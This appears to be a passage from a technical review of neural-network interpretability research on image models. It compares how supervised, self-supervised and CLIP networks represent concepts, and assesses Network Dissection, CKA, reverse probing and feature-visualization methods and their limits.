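The 71% may slightly understate the method's accuracy. It covers all 194 neurons, but only 102 passed the cut-off in the longer-trained version of the network, so it probably includes many labels too weak to enter the count. The gap between 194 and 102 also suggests that people could describe far more neurons than the method counts as detectors.

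In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels, the lowest rate for any kind of label in that layer. They accepted 96% of the human-written descriptions of the same texture neurons, so people could make sense of these neurons, but the program often described them badly. The sample included only 23 texture neurons, all from a supervised network. The low rate is still a concern because the best-known finding about the self-supervised networks is that they have many texture detectors, and that comparison used the same layer.

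### Concepts outside the vocabulary

A neuron can only get a label that is in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to the corner of a room, for which Broden has no word. A neuron can also be too specific to score well. One that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will have a low IoU for "chair", because its mask covers very little of that concept. In the sound network, 208 of the 256 neurons fell below the cut-off. Some may have scored low because they respond to nothing that a person could describe, and others because they respond consistently to something that Broden doesn't name.

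This probably affects some networks more than others, which makes it more harmful to the comparison. Broden's concepts are things that people have names for, and supervised networks learn from labels that people chose. A network trained on jigsaw puzzles has no such reason to develop neurons that match English nouns. A neuron that detects the corner of a room might help it work out where a piece belongs, but would not add to its count of concept detectors.

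The vocabulary can also affect comparisons between supervised networks. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, and "dog" is the most common label among the object detectors in networks trained on it. Under the rule for unique detectors, all neurons with that label together count as one concept, even if each responds to a different breed. Places networks may have an advantage, because one of Broden's main sources, ADE, is a collection of labelled scenes.

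The 12 self-supervised networks had fewer neurons that matched Broden's words, especially its words for objects, than the supervised networks did. Zhou and colleagues concluded that self-supervised training is much weaker than supervised training at producing interpretable concepts, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports.

### Detectors and accuracy

The team also tested whether networks with more detectors have more useful representations. They trained linear probes on each network's last convolutional layer to perform new tasks, such as recognizing human actions and indoor scenes. The probes tended to be more accurate for networks with more unique object detectors.

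However, the networks formed two clear clusters, one supervised and the other self-supervised. The supervised networks had more object detectors and much higher accuracy. Two such clusters are enough to produce a positive correlation, even if detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster. The ResNet trained on ImageNet was the most accurate network on human actions, although the ResNet trained on Places had more object detectors. In the experiments with batch normalization and wider layers, the count changed a great deal while accuracy hardly changed.

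The clusters also limit what the comparison can show about self-supervised training in general. The self-supervised networks of 2015 to 2017 were much worse than the supervised ones at recognizing things. Their lack of object detectors could result from training without labels, or it could be typical of any network that has learned little about objects. The 2017 data cannot separate these explanations because they include no self-supervised network that performed as well as a supervised one. Such networks arrived a few years later with contrastive learning and DINO, and researchers have since dissected a contrastive model.

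## Do newer self-supervised models differ inside from supervised ones?

Yejin You dissected a contrastive network and an equivalent supervised one in a 2021 MIT master's thesis, *Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability*, advised by two members of the Network Dissection team. The contrastive network's neurons tended to match parts of objects, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while the supervised network's tended to match the whole dog or person.

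The contrastive representation was also less sparse, meaning more of its neurons were active at once. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, indicated that the contrastive network relied on more specific parts of the image. Its representation also transferred better to fine-grained classification, which distinguishes between similar categories, such as dog breeds.

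### What one pair of networks can establish

These findings are consistent with each other, because closely related categories often differ in some part, such as the shape of a beak, and neurons for parts should help to tell them apart. But in a comparison of two networks, any two differences will occur together, whether or not one causes the other. The thesis shows that a network can develop neurons for nameable parts of objects without training on labels, but it can't show that contrastive training generally has this effect.

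A contrastive method combines several training choices, so it is hard to tell which one causes a difference in the neurons. For example, these networks usually learn from heavily cropped photographs, which often show only half a dog. A supervised network might also develop neurons for half a dog if it learned from the same crops, and training one more network would test this. Random starting weights are probably a smaller problem, since Zhou and colleagues got similar numbers of detectors when they trained one AlexNet three times.

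The labels also need careful interpretation. A later version of Network Dissection includes "person-left" and "mountain-top" among its object parts, and a neuron that matches the top half of a dog may be responding to ears, or to heads in general.

### Thirteen self-supervised networks and a supervised one

In *Inter-model Interpretability*, Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022) dissected many more networks: 13 self-supervised ones (their list names 14), one supervised one and one with random weights. All were ResNet-50s, and all the trained ones learned from ImageNet, which removes the differences in architecture and training images that made the 2017 comparison hard to interpret.

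Their version of Network Dissection uses a separate network to outline up to 1,825 concepts in each photograph, so nobody has to label the pixels by hand. They applied it to the 2,048 neurons of the last layer, with the usual cut-off of 0.04. The supervised network's neurons matched about 90 different concepts, and so did BYOL's and DeepCluster v2's. BYOL learns to match its outputs for two views of an image, and DeepCluster v2 learns to predict groups found in its own representations.

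This largely answers the question the 2017 data left open. Networks trained without labels can match as many concepts as a supervised network, so the early networks probably lacked object detectors because the early methods were weak. However, the supervised network used more neurons for its 90 concepts, over 800 compared with fewer than 700 for BYOL and DeepCluster v2.

SimCLR's result is much stranger because both of its versions matched fewer concepts than the network with random weights, whose neurons overlapped only by chance with common things such as sky, floor and people. SimCLR performs well on other tests, and Mustapha and colleagues suggest that it encodes information differently.

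They then described each network by how many of its neurons matched each of 144 concepts, and used principal component analysis to find the main ways these profiles varied. Three components captured 88% of the variation. The first mostly tracks how many neurons match materials, such as fur and skin, and to a lesser degree object parts. The second tracks how many match objects.

The networks fell into three groups. InsDis, PIRL and the first version of MoCo, all contrastive, had many neurons for materials. The second version of MoCo was in a group with many neurons for objects. The third group included the supervised network, BYOL, and two methods that cluster images, DeepCluster v2 and SwAV, so the supervised network was not separate from the self-supervised ones. A few changes to MoCo's training, such as stronger distortions and more passes through the data, were enough to move it from one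 group to another.

This only partly supports You's contrast between parts and wholes, because some contrastive networks lean towards whole objects. The link with fine-grained transfer looks even weaker, because accuracy at identifying aircraft and car models was correlated with the second number, which tracks objects. If neurons for parts explained good transfer, one would expect a correlation with the first number instead.

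Mustapha and colleagues also averaged the predictions of each pair of networks to check whether networks with very different concept profiles complement each other. Pairs with very different profiles did not reliably gain more accuracy than pairs with similar ones. Networks with different concept profiles therefore do not necessarily contain different information.

### Groups of images that people can learn

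Dissection misses any concept its vocabulary doesn't name. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) avoids this problem by testing whether people can learn a concept from examples, without having to name it.

The experiment used groups of images instead of neurons. SeLa, a self-supervised method, sorts images into clusters as it learns. For MoCo, the clusters came from k-means, a standard procedure that groups images with similar activations. Each method gave 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs. A participant saw ten images from one cluster, then two new images, and had to pick the one from the same cluster. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

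To find out how closely the clusters followed ImageNet's own classes, they calculated each cluster's purity:

purity = 1 − H / log 1000

H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. It is zero if every image has the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. An even spread over ten labels gives a purity of 0.67.

People did very well even on mixed clusters. At a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, equivalent to an even spread over 16 to 32 labels, they chose correctly 97.2% of the time for SeLa and 96.5% for MoCo, compared with 99.0% for real ImageNet classes. Some clusters reflect sensible distinctions that ImageNet lacks, such as indoor versus beach volleyball. Accuracy dropped substantially only on the most mixed clusters, to 71.8% for SeLa and 89.8% for MoCo.

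Accuracy fell sharply, to between 55% and 75%, when the wrong image came from the most similar other cluster. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so the networks had probably split many natural groups into pieces that people couldn't tell apart.

In another version, participants saw a written description instead of the ten examples. They usually did slightly worse, but for some clusters a phrase like "low quality photo" worked better than the pictures.

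Laina and colleagues did not test a supervised network, so their results can't show which kind of training produces more learnable groups. The results do show that self-supervised networks organize images in ways that people understand but a fixed list of labels doesn't cover. The two networks' clusters also resembled each other more than either set resembled ImageNet's classes, although the methods are quite different.

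### Predicting the clusters from the labels

Two years later, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, replaced the human participants with a calculation, and this time they included supervised networks. A linear probe predicts labels from a representation. Their reverse probe starts from the labels and predicts which of 1,000 clusters an image falls into. The labels cover ImageNet's classes as well as other objects, scenes, materials and textures. The score is based on mutual information:

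I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

The first term is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before one knows its labels, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The normalized score is 100 if the labels always determine the cluster, leaving no uncertainty, and 0 if they give no information about it.

The reverse probe can detect combinations that a linear probe misses. Suppose a network puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles into four tight clusters, with the two red clusters at opposite corners. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour does no better than chance. The reverse probe still scores high, because "red" and "square" together identify one cluster.

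| Network | Training | Linear probe (%) | Reverse probe (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | OBoW | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | PCL v2 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | – | 83.2 |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Vision transformer | MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | – | 94.4 |

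The two scores are strongly correlated, but they don't rank the methods identically. Among the ResNet-50s, DINO beats PCL v2 by almost eight points on the linear probe but only matches it on the reverse probe. Laina and colleagues found that methods which cluster images during training, such as PCL v2 and OBoW, tend to do better on the reverse probe than their linear accuracy would suggest. Small gaps call for caution, though, because training MoCo v2 for 800 passes through the data instead of 200 raised its reverse probe score from 64.8 to 69.0.

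The supervised networks have a clear lead, but the test favours them. The clusters consist of ImageNet photographs, and the labels include the ImageNet classes that the supervised networks learned to predict for those same photographs, so their lead mostly confirms that the training worked. Architecture matters about as much as supervision. DINO scores almost 13 points higher with a transformer than with a ResNet-50, while the supervised ResNet-50 scores about 12 points higher than the best self-supervised ResNet-50.

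With ImageNet's classes as the only labels, the reverse probe scored 47.7 for the first version of MoCo and 67.7 for the third, so the newer network sorts images more by object class. Adding texture labels raised the first version's score by 1.0 but slightly lowered the third's, so they don't help explain the newer network's clusters. Like the dissection by Mustapha and colleagues, these results suggest that the texture-heavy networks of 2017 were not typical of all networks trained without labels.

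### Where the networks diverge

The results of all these methods depend on the layer examined. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares two networks from first layer to last using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two whole layers from 0 to 1.

The experimenter runs the same m images through both networks. For each layer, one subtracts every neuron's average activation, then fills in an m by m table with an entry for each pair of images. The entry is found by multiplying the two images' activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products, so it is high if the layer treats the two images alike. Call the tables K and L. Then

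CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. The version Grigg and colleagues used multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, apart from a constant that cancels out. CKA is 1 if the tables are identical or one is a scaled-up copy of the other.

CKA compares how two layers relate the images to each other and pays no attention to individual neurons. A made-up example with two tiny networks shows what this means:

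| | Cat by day | Cat by night | Car by day | Car by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Network A, neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Network B, neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Network B, neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Network A has a neuron that separates cats from cars and another that separates day from night. Network B has neither, because its neurons are the sum and difference of A's. Every entry in B's table of image pairs is exactly twice the entry in A's, so their CKA is 1. (If A lost its day-and-night neuron, the CKA would fall to 0.71.) Dissection would find a cat detector only in A. Two layers can therefore have high CKA and very different neurons, so the results of Grigg and colleagues don't contradict You's.

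Grigg and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with SimCLR and three with supervision on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to a running total. The running totals in the two kinds of network were similar through the middle layers, although the blocks' outputs were quite different beyond the first few layers. The similarity between the totals then dropped quickly in the last group of blocks.

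Each network became fitted to its own task. The supervised representation moved sharply towards the ten classes at the end of the network, while SimCLR's became less and less sensitive to distortions of the image. The supervised networks did not develop this insensitivity, even when Grigg and colleagues tested them with milder distortions. SimCLR did separate the classes better from layer to layer, although it was trained without labels.

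The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes and the supervised ones for 300, with different distortions, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. The evidence that the middle layers are similar also comes only from this study, which used small, simple images. If the similarity holds more widely, it matters for dissection because dissection usually examines the last layer, where training methods would differ most.

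There is better evidence that supervised and self-supervised models have similar early layers. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people examined features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from every layer of a standard vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. The paper describes edges, curves and simple textures as universal features that transformers share with convolutional networks. Grigg and colleagues also found that the earliest layers were alike and suggested basic edge filters as the reason.

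### Six ways to train the same transformer

*Teaching Matters*, by Walmer, Suri and colleagues, compared six transformers of the same size. One learned from labels, and another was CLIP. DINO and MoCo v3 learned to match different views of an image, and MAE and BEiT learned to fill in missing patches.

The networks' attention differed most in the later layers. In DINO and MoCo, it centred on the main object. In the supervised network and CLIP, it formed sparse, repeating patterns with no obvious relation to the image. MAE and BEiT had a mixture of the two, perhaps because they have to reconstruct every part of the picture. However, all six networks distinguished foreground objects from background by the early or middle layers.

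Walmer and colleagues compared what the networks represent by averaging activations over the patches that cover an object or a part of one, clustering these averages, and measuring how consistently each cluster contained one kind of thing. The supervised network and CLIP were far ahead on whole objects. The supervised network was also the best on parts, but DINO and MoCo came close to it and beat CLIP. This is the closest thing to a replication of You's result. In both studies, networks that learn by matching views did relatively better on parts than on wholes, although in Walmer's study they did not beat the supervised network on either.

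The networks' performance on practical tasks also varied. The table gives each one's best score, with the layer it came from in brackets.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Video segmentation (0–1) | Matching points between images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
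| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

The ImageNet figures come from giving each photograph the label of its nearest neighbours in the representation. DINO scores about 8 points below the supervised network and 31 points above MAE, which is also self-supervised. The supervised network had an advantage on this test because it had trained on ImageNet labels, including those of a larger version of the dataset.

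As in the study by Mustapha and colleagues, human labels do not divide the networks most sharply. Self-supervised methods differ from each other at least as much as some of them differ from supervised training. MAE is not simply the opposite of DINO either. Walmer and colleagues calculated CKA for the class tokens in the last layer and found MAE as similar to DINO and MoCo as it was to BEiT, although MAE's training objective does not apply to its class token.

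Comparing models' layers by number can be misleading, because layers at the same position can do different jobs. All of BEiT's best scores come from the eighth or ninth of its 12 layers, because its last layers specialize in reconstructing the image. MAE leaves reconstruction to a separate network, which researchers discard after training, so dissecting the last layer of both models is not a like-for-like comparison.

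### Concepts that CLIP has and other networks seem to lack

The most striking claims about newer networks concern language supervision. Besides the morbidity neuron, Ghiasi and colleagues describe a CLIP neuron for music. Its constructed image looks like a disco ball, and the photographs that activate it most include boomboxes, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. Another neuron responds to scenes viewed from above, and another to many copies of the same thing, whatever it is.

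They suggest that CLIP has to organize objects at a higher level because captions are far more varied than 1,000 class names. That is plausible, but they did not count each network's neurons for broad concepts. They also compared CLIP only with transformers trained as classifiers, so it remains open whether a self-supervised network would have a music neuron.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with a self-supervised network, DINOv2, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They looked at features that sparse autoencoders had found in the activations, 24,576 for each network. One CLIP feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

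Stevens and colleagues then searched DINOv2 for counterparts to the CLIP features. The closest match to the Brazilian feature did respond to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. The closest match to the crash feature missed some of the examples. They conclude that language supervision gives CLIP cultural knowledge and abstract concepts that training on images alone does not.

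Their evidence that CLIP has certain features is much stronger than their evidence that DINOv2 lacks them. They chose features that looked good in CLIP and then searched for them in DINOv2, which can only make DINOv2 look poorer. Starting from DINOv2 might have turned up features with no counterpart in CLIP. DINOv2 could also represent Brazil through a combination of features, much as CLIP seems to represent San Francisco. A linear probe for Brazilian images on both networks would test this directly.

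Stevens and colleagues also changed features to see whether the output changed. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature in DINOv2 made a classifier label the sand as earth or water, with little effect on the rest of the image. These are good tests of those features, but they don't test the difference between the networks, because the evidence for that difference comes from the Brazil and crash features.

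There is now good evidence that CLIP has units for broad concepts. Goh and colleagues found them in CLIP's convolutional networks, and the other two teams found them in its transformers using different methods. The evidence that other models lack such units comes from one comparison with classifiers and one with DINOv2, and neither included MAE, DINOv3 or SigLIP.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the captions. CLIP learned from images from across the web, which probably include far more flags, landmarks and cartoons than ImageNet does. Training a self-supervised network on CLIP's images without the captions, then looking for the same concepts in that network and in CLIP, would help separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

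## Can pictures of a neuron's preferred input be trusted?

Some of the evidence that CLIP has neurons for broad concepts comes from feature visualization, such as the image of a disco ball that Ghiasi and colleagues generated for the music neuron. Such an image helps compare networks only if it shows which ordinary photographs the neuron responds to, and researchers have found several reasons to doubt that it always does.

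### Can people predict a neuron's response?

One test is whether the images help a person predict what the neuron will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tried this with neurons from many layers of Inception V1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it very little. The images were either photographs or constructed by the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly.

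In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with constructed images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who chose correctly 72% of the time with constructed images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 64% for a constructed image and 73% for a photograph.

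The constructed images were clearly informative, but ordinary photographs were more so. Participants had to make predictions about other photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice because the point of explaining a neuron is usually to explain its response to natural images. This seems right for comparisons of training methods, since the claim that CLIP has a music neuron is about how that neuron responds to real pictures.

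Borowski and colleagues also checked whether researchers publish only their most flattering examples. Participants did slightly better on neurons chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts did no better than laypeople.

These accuracies are close to a best case, because the two photographs always came from opposite extremes. The experiment also used only one network. Borowski and colleagues warn that their task can't show whether the images help people compare different networks, which they would have to do to compare training methods.

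### Constructed images take a different path

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested feature visualization without relying on human judgement. They fed constructed images back into Inception V1 and recorded the activations in every layer. If an image constructed for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

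They constructed images for neurons in the last layer, where each neuron stands for one ImageNet class, so it is clear what each is meant to detect. To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

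For each layer, they averaged this correlation over three kinds of pair:

- r_same, for two photographs of the same class
- r_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- r_vis, for a constructed image and a photograph of the class it represents

They then rescaled the result:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that a constructed cat resembles a photograph of a cat as much as another photograph of a cat does. A score of 0 means that it resembles it no more than a photograph of a pizza does. For example, if r_same is 0.40, r_diff is 0.30 and r_vis is 0.32, the score is 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

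The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes, with ten constructed images for each, and a sample of the possible pairs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying, because a constructed image could have strange colours and textures but still show the right object. Low scores in the middle layers are a bigger problem, since Olah and colleagues describe some of these layers as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. The rise in scores in the last layers is less reassuring than it looks, because the activations have to become more similar at some point when the optimization directly targets the class's output.

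The constructed images are unlike anything the network saw in training, but unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain why they failed. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from NINCO, a dataset that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a constructed image and a matching ImageNet photograph did. Constructed images may, however, be much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO's images are.

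Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is strong for the class neurons of one network, visualized with one method. It is weaker for the hidden neurons that most comparisons of training methods examine, because the check covered only the last layer. They suggest that the different paths may explain why Borowski's participants did better with photographs, but this is a guess, because those participants were mostly judging neurons in earlier layers.

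### Two neurons with the same picture

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that one can build a network whose visualizations do not reflect its behaviour on natural images. They proved that no method based only on a neuron's strongest and weakest inputs can guarantee a reliable account of an unknown network, though a better method might avoid some of these failures.

For example, suppose two neurons respond only to x, the share of an image covered in stripes. Neuron A's activation is x⁴ and neuron B's is 1 − (1 − x)⁴.

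| Striped share of the image | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1 |

A perfect feature visualization would give the same picture for both neurons, with stripes from edge to edge. The images that activate them least would also match, with no stripes at all. But the neurons respond differently to any image partly filled with stripes. If a zebra fills half of a photograph, A barely responds and B responds almost as strongly as it can. Someone who had only the two extreme images and their activations could do no better than guess an activation of 0.5 for the zebra photograph, which would be wrong by 0.44 for either neuron.

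The theorem generalizes this. Let f be a neuron's activation, with a minimum of f_min and a maximum of f_max. Suppose we know both values and the images that produce them, and have some rule for predicting f on other images. Then there is always a neuron with exactly these extremes for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing the midpoint between a neuron's minimum and maximum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. One theorem shows that the images can't guarantee a smaller error, so in the worst case they don't help predict the neuron's activation on a new image. A second theorem shows that they can't even guarantee correctly predicting whether that activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

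These results hold for neural networks in general, and would hold even if we knew that a neuron's activation only rises as its inputs rise. Knowing that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to another would help with the second, easier question. In the cases Geirhos and colleagues considered, they could guarantee exact predictions only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input number, while an image has many thousands of numbers.

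The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often visualizations mislead in typical networks. The functions in the proof are very simple, so training could plausibly produce similar ones, but nobody knows how often it does. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, which is compatible with the theorem because a person can still be right about many neurons. But there is no known way to tell in advance which neurons' visualizations are misleading.

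Photographs from across a neuron's whole range of activation would easily distinguish A from B, though top-activating photographs alone might not, because they also come from the extreme of that range. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of photographs in *Feature Visualization*, noting that optimization generally produces a single extreme example and that even a genuine example may show only one side of what a neuron responds to.

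### Differences that come from the method

The visualization method may suit one network better than another, which is a further problem when comparing networks. An image's appearance depends partly on choices unrelated to the neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularizers because earlier versions of the technique had produced less recognizable images.

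The optimization can also end at different peaks depending on the starting image. Geirhos and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose how many steps to run.

The best evidence that the network's architecture matters comes from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They explain the problem by treating an image as a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine waves for sharp detail. The method of Olah and colleagues adjusts these waves and boosts the broad ones. It works on VGG, an older convolutional network, with about a dozen random transformations of the image during optimization. It fails on a vision transformer and a newer ResNet, however many transformations one uses.

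Fel and colleagues constructed ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class neurons. On average, the fine waves in these images were much stronger than those in ImageNet photographs. They saw no such excess in VGG or LeNet, an even older network.

The neurons compared in the VGG network and the transformer were class neurons, so their meaning was known. The transformer had a neuron for the class "white shark", for example, whether or not the method could produce a recognizable picture of one. Someone comparing the two models with this method could still easily conclude that the transformer's neurons are less meaningful. A noisy image might mean that a neuron has no clear preference, or only that the method failed to find it. The same ambiguity affects the noise that Ghiasi and colleagues got from entries inside a transformer's attention layers.

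The same regularizer may work well on only one of the two networks. Tuning it separately for each network may produce clearer images, but then any difference between the two networks' images could come from the tuning.

Keeping the architecture fixed removes only one source of error. According to Fel and colleagues, the fine patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Training can therefore affect how clear the pictures of a neuron's preferred input look, even if the neurons detect the same concepts. Supervised and self-supervised networks could differ in the same way.

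### Attempts to repair the method

Fel and colleagues' own solution, called MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average in natural photographs. The optimization can only change each wave's phase, which determines where its peaks fall. If r stands for the fixed strengths and φ for the phases, the constructed image is

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves back together. The optimization looks for the φ that activates the neuron most. The choice to fix r rather than φ comes from experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO also needs only two kinds of random change during optimization, which are cropping and added noise.

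An experiment tested the visualizations on 174 people. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden, and guessed which copy a particular class neuron would prefer. Some participants were also shown visualizations from the older method, others were shown MACO visualizations, and a control group was shown none. MACO raised the odds of a correct answer to between 2 and 2.5 times those of the control group. The older method made no statistically significant difference.

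This is good evidence that MACO improves on the older method. However, no group saw natural photographs, so the study can't show that MACO images are as useful as photographs. Participants also found the transformer harder to predict than VGG or ResNet-50, but its questions may have been harder. The statistical analysis assumed the same gap between models in every group, including the people who saw no visualizations, so it can't separate harder questions from a real difference in interpretability.

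MACO's images also activate the neurons less strongly than they could. In a test on one transformer, leaving out the cropping and noise raised the class neuron's activation from about 5 to nearly 12, but made the images less natural. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, revealing it may require an unnatural image.

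*VITAL* (2025) makes a similar attempt by matching the constructed image's statistics more closely to those of real images. It reports clearer results than MACO, supported by two human studies.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a larger change. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues of Network Dissection.) They argue that a regularizer acts as a hidden assumption about what images look like. Maximizing a(x) − R(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

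e^{a(x)} × e^{−R(x)}

The first factor depends on the neuron and the second only on the regularizer, so the final image reflects the regularizer as well as the neuron's preferred input.

They also object to looking for a single most probable image, because it may be very unlike typical images. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row, but almost every sequence one sees has around 60 heads.

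Their method instead draws many images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^{βs(x)}

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, and β controls how strongly the method favours high activations. If β is 1, raising an image's activation by 2 makes it about seven times more likely to appear. A diffusion model, which is an image generator trained on large numbers of pictures, supplies an approximation of p(x).

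The researchers tested the new method on 100 random features that a sparse autoencoder variant had found in a DINOv3 network. Raters saw four images per feature without knowing which method had made them, and scored how clearly the images shared a concept from 1 to 4. Four people gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Two AI raters also gave the new method higher scores. The methods had been tuned to reach similar activations, so weaker activation doesn't explain why the new method's images were clearer.

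But the raters judged clarity, and nobody tested whether they could predict a feature's response to new photographs. A diffusion model tends to produce recognizable things, which could make a feature seem more like a familiar concept than it is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on. The method is also slower than ordinary optimization and needs more memory.

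Sampling many images gives a better idea of a feature's range than a single picture, but comparisons between networks can still be misleading. If the diffusion model is better at generating what one network responds to, that network's features will look clearer. Neither this study nor Fel's compared training methods while holding everything else fixed.

### Visualizations for exploration

Critics and defenders of feature visualization disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Geirhos and colleagues consider the method useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming claims about it. They recommend always combining feature visualization with other methods, including natural images. Even *Feature Visualization* says that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

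Defenders also make the good argument that constructed images can help separate things that always appear together in the top-activating photographs, like the lizard and the gravel. If a constructed image contains gravel but no lizard, the experimenter can test the neuron on photographs of each without the other. If the neuron responds only to the gravel, that is good evidence that it prefers gravel, however the constructed image was made.

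In a comparison of training methods, a neuron's responses to photographs deserve more weight than its constructed images. Even without the disco ball, the top-activating photographs would still suggest that CLIP's music neuron responds to music. If another network's constructed images showed only texture, that alone would be poor evidence that it lacked a music neuron. Its responses to the same photographs would be a much better test.

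## Does a label say what a neuron does?

Researchers who rely on photographs instead of constructed images usually choose the few that activate a neuron most and find a name that fits all of them. They then use that name to describe the neuron's behaviour on every image, including thousands that nobody looked at.

Suppose a neuron responds to 1,000 images in a collection of 50,000, and all nine of its top images show dogs. This table, with invented numbers, sorts the 1,000 images by activation:

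| Activation | Images | Images of dogs | Share showing dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 6 to 9 | 91 | 61 | 67% |
| 3 to 6 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| 1 to 3 | 600 | 110 | 18% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The label "dog" fits all of the top nine images but only 30% of the 1,000 images that activate the neuron. The other 700 might show rugs, fur coats and soft toys, in which case "shaggy texture" would be a better label. If the collection contains 5,000 photographs of dogs, the neuron also does not respond to 94% of them.

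Nine images drawn at random from the 1,000 would all show dogs only about once in 50,000 draws, so the neuron's strongest activations do favour dogs. But the researcher picked the top nine for their high activation, which makes them a poor sample of the other images.

Strong activations matter more than weak ones, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight. But the label is still inadequate when activation strength is taken into account. If the activations in the four rows average 10, 7, 4 and 2, dogs account for only 39% of the neuron's total activation. It is safer to sample images from the neuron's whole range, as the CLIP team did with its East Africa neuron.

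### A different collection, a different label

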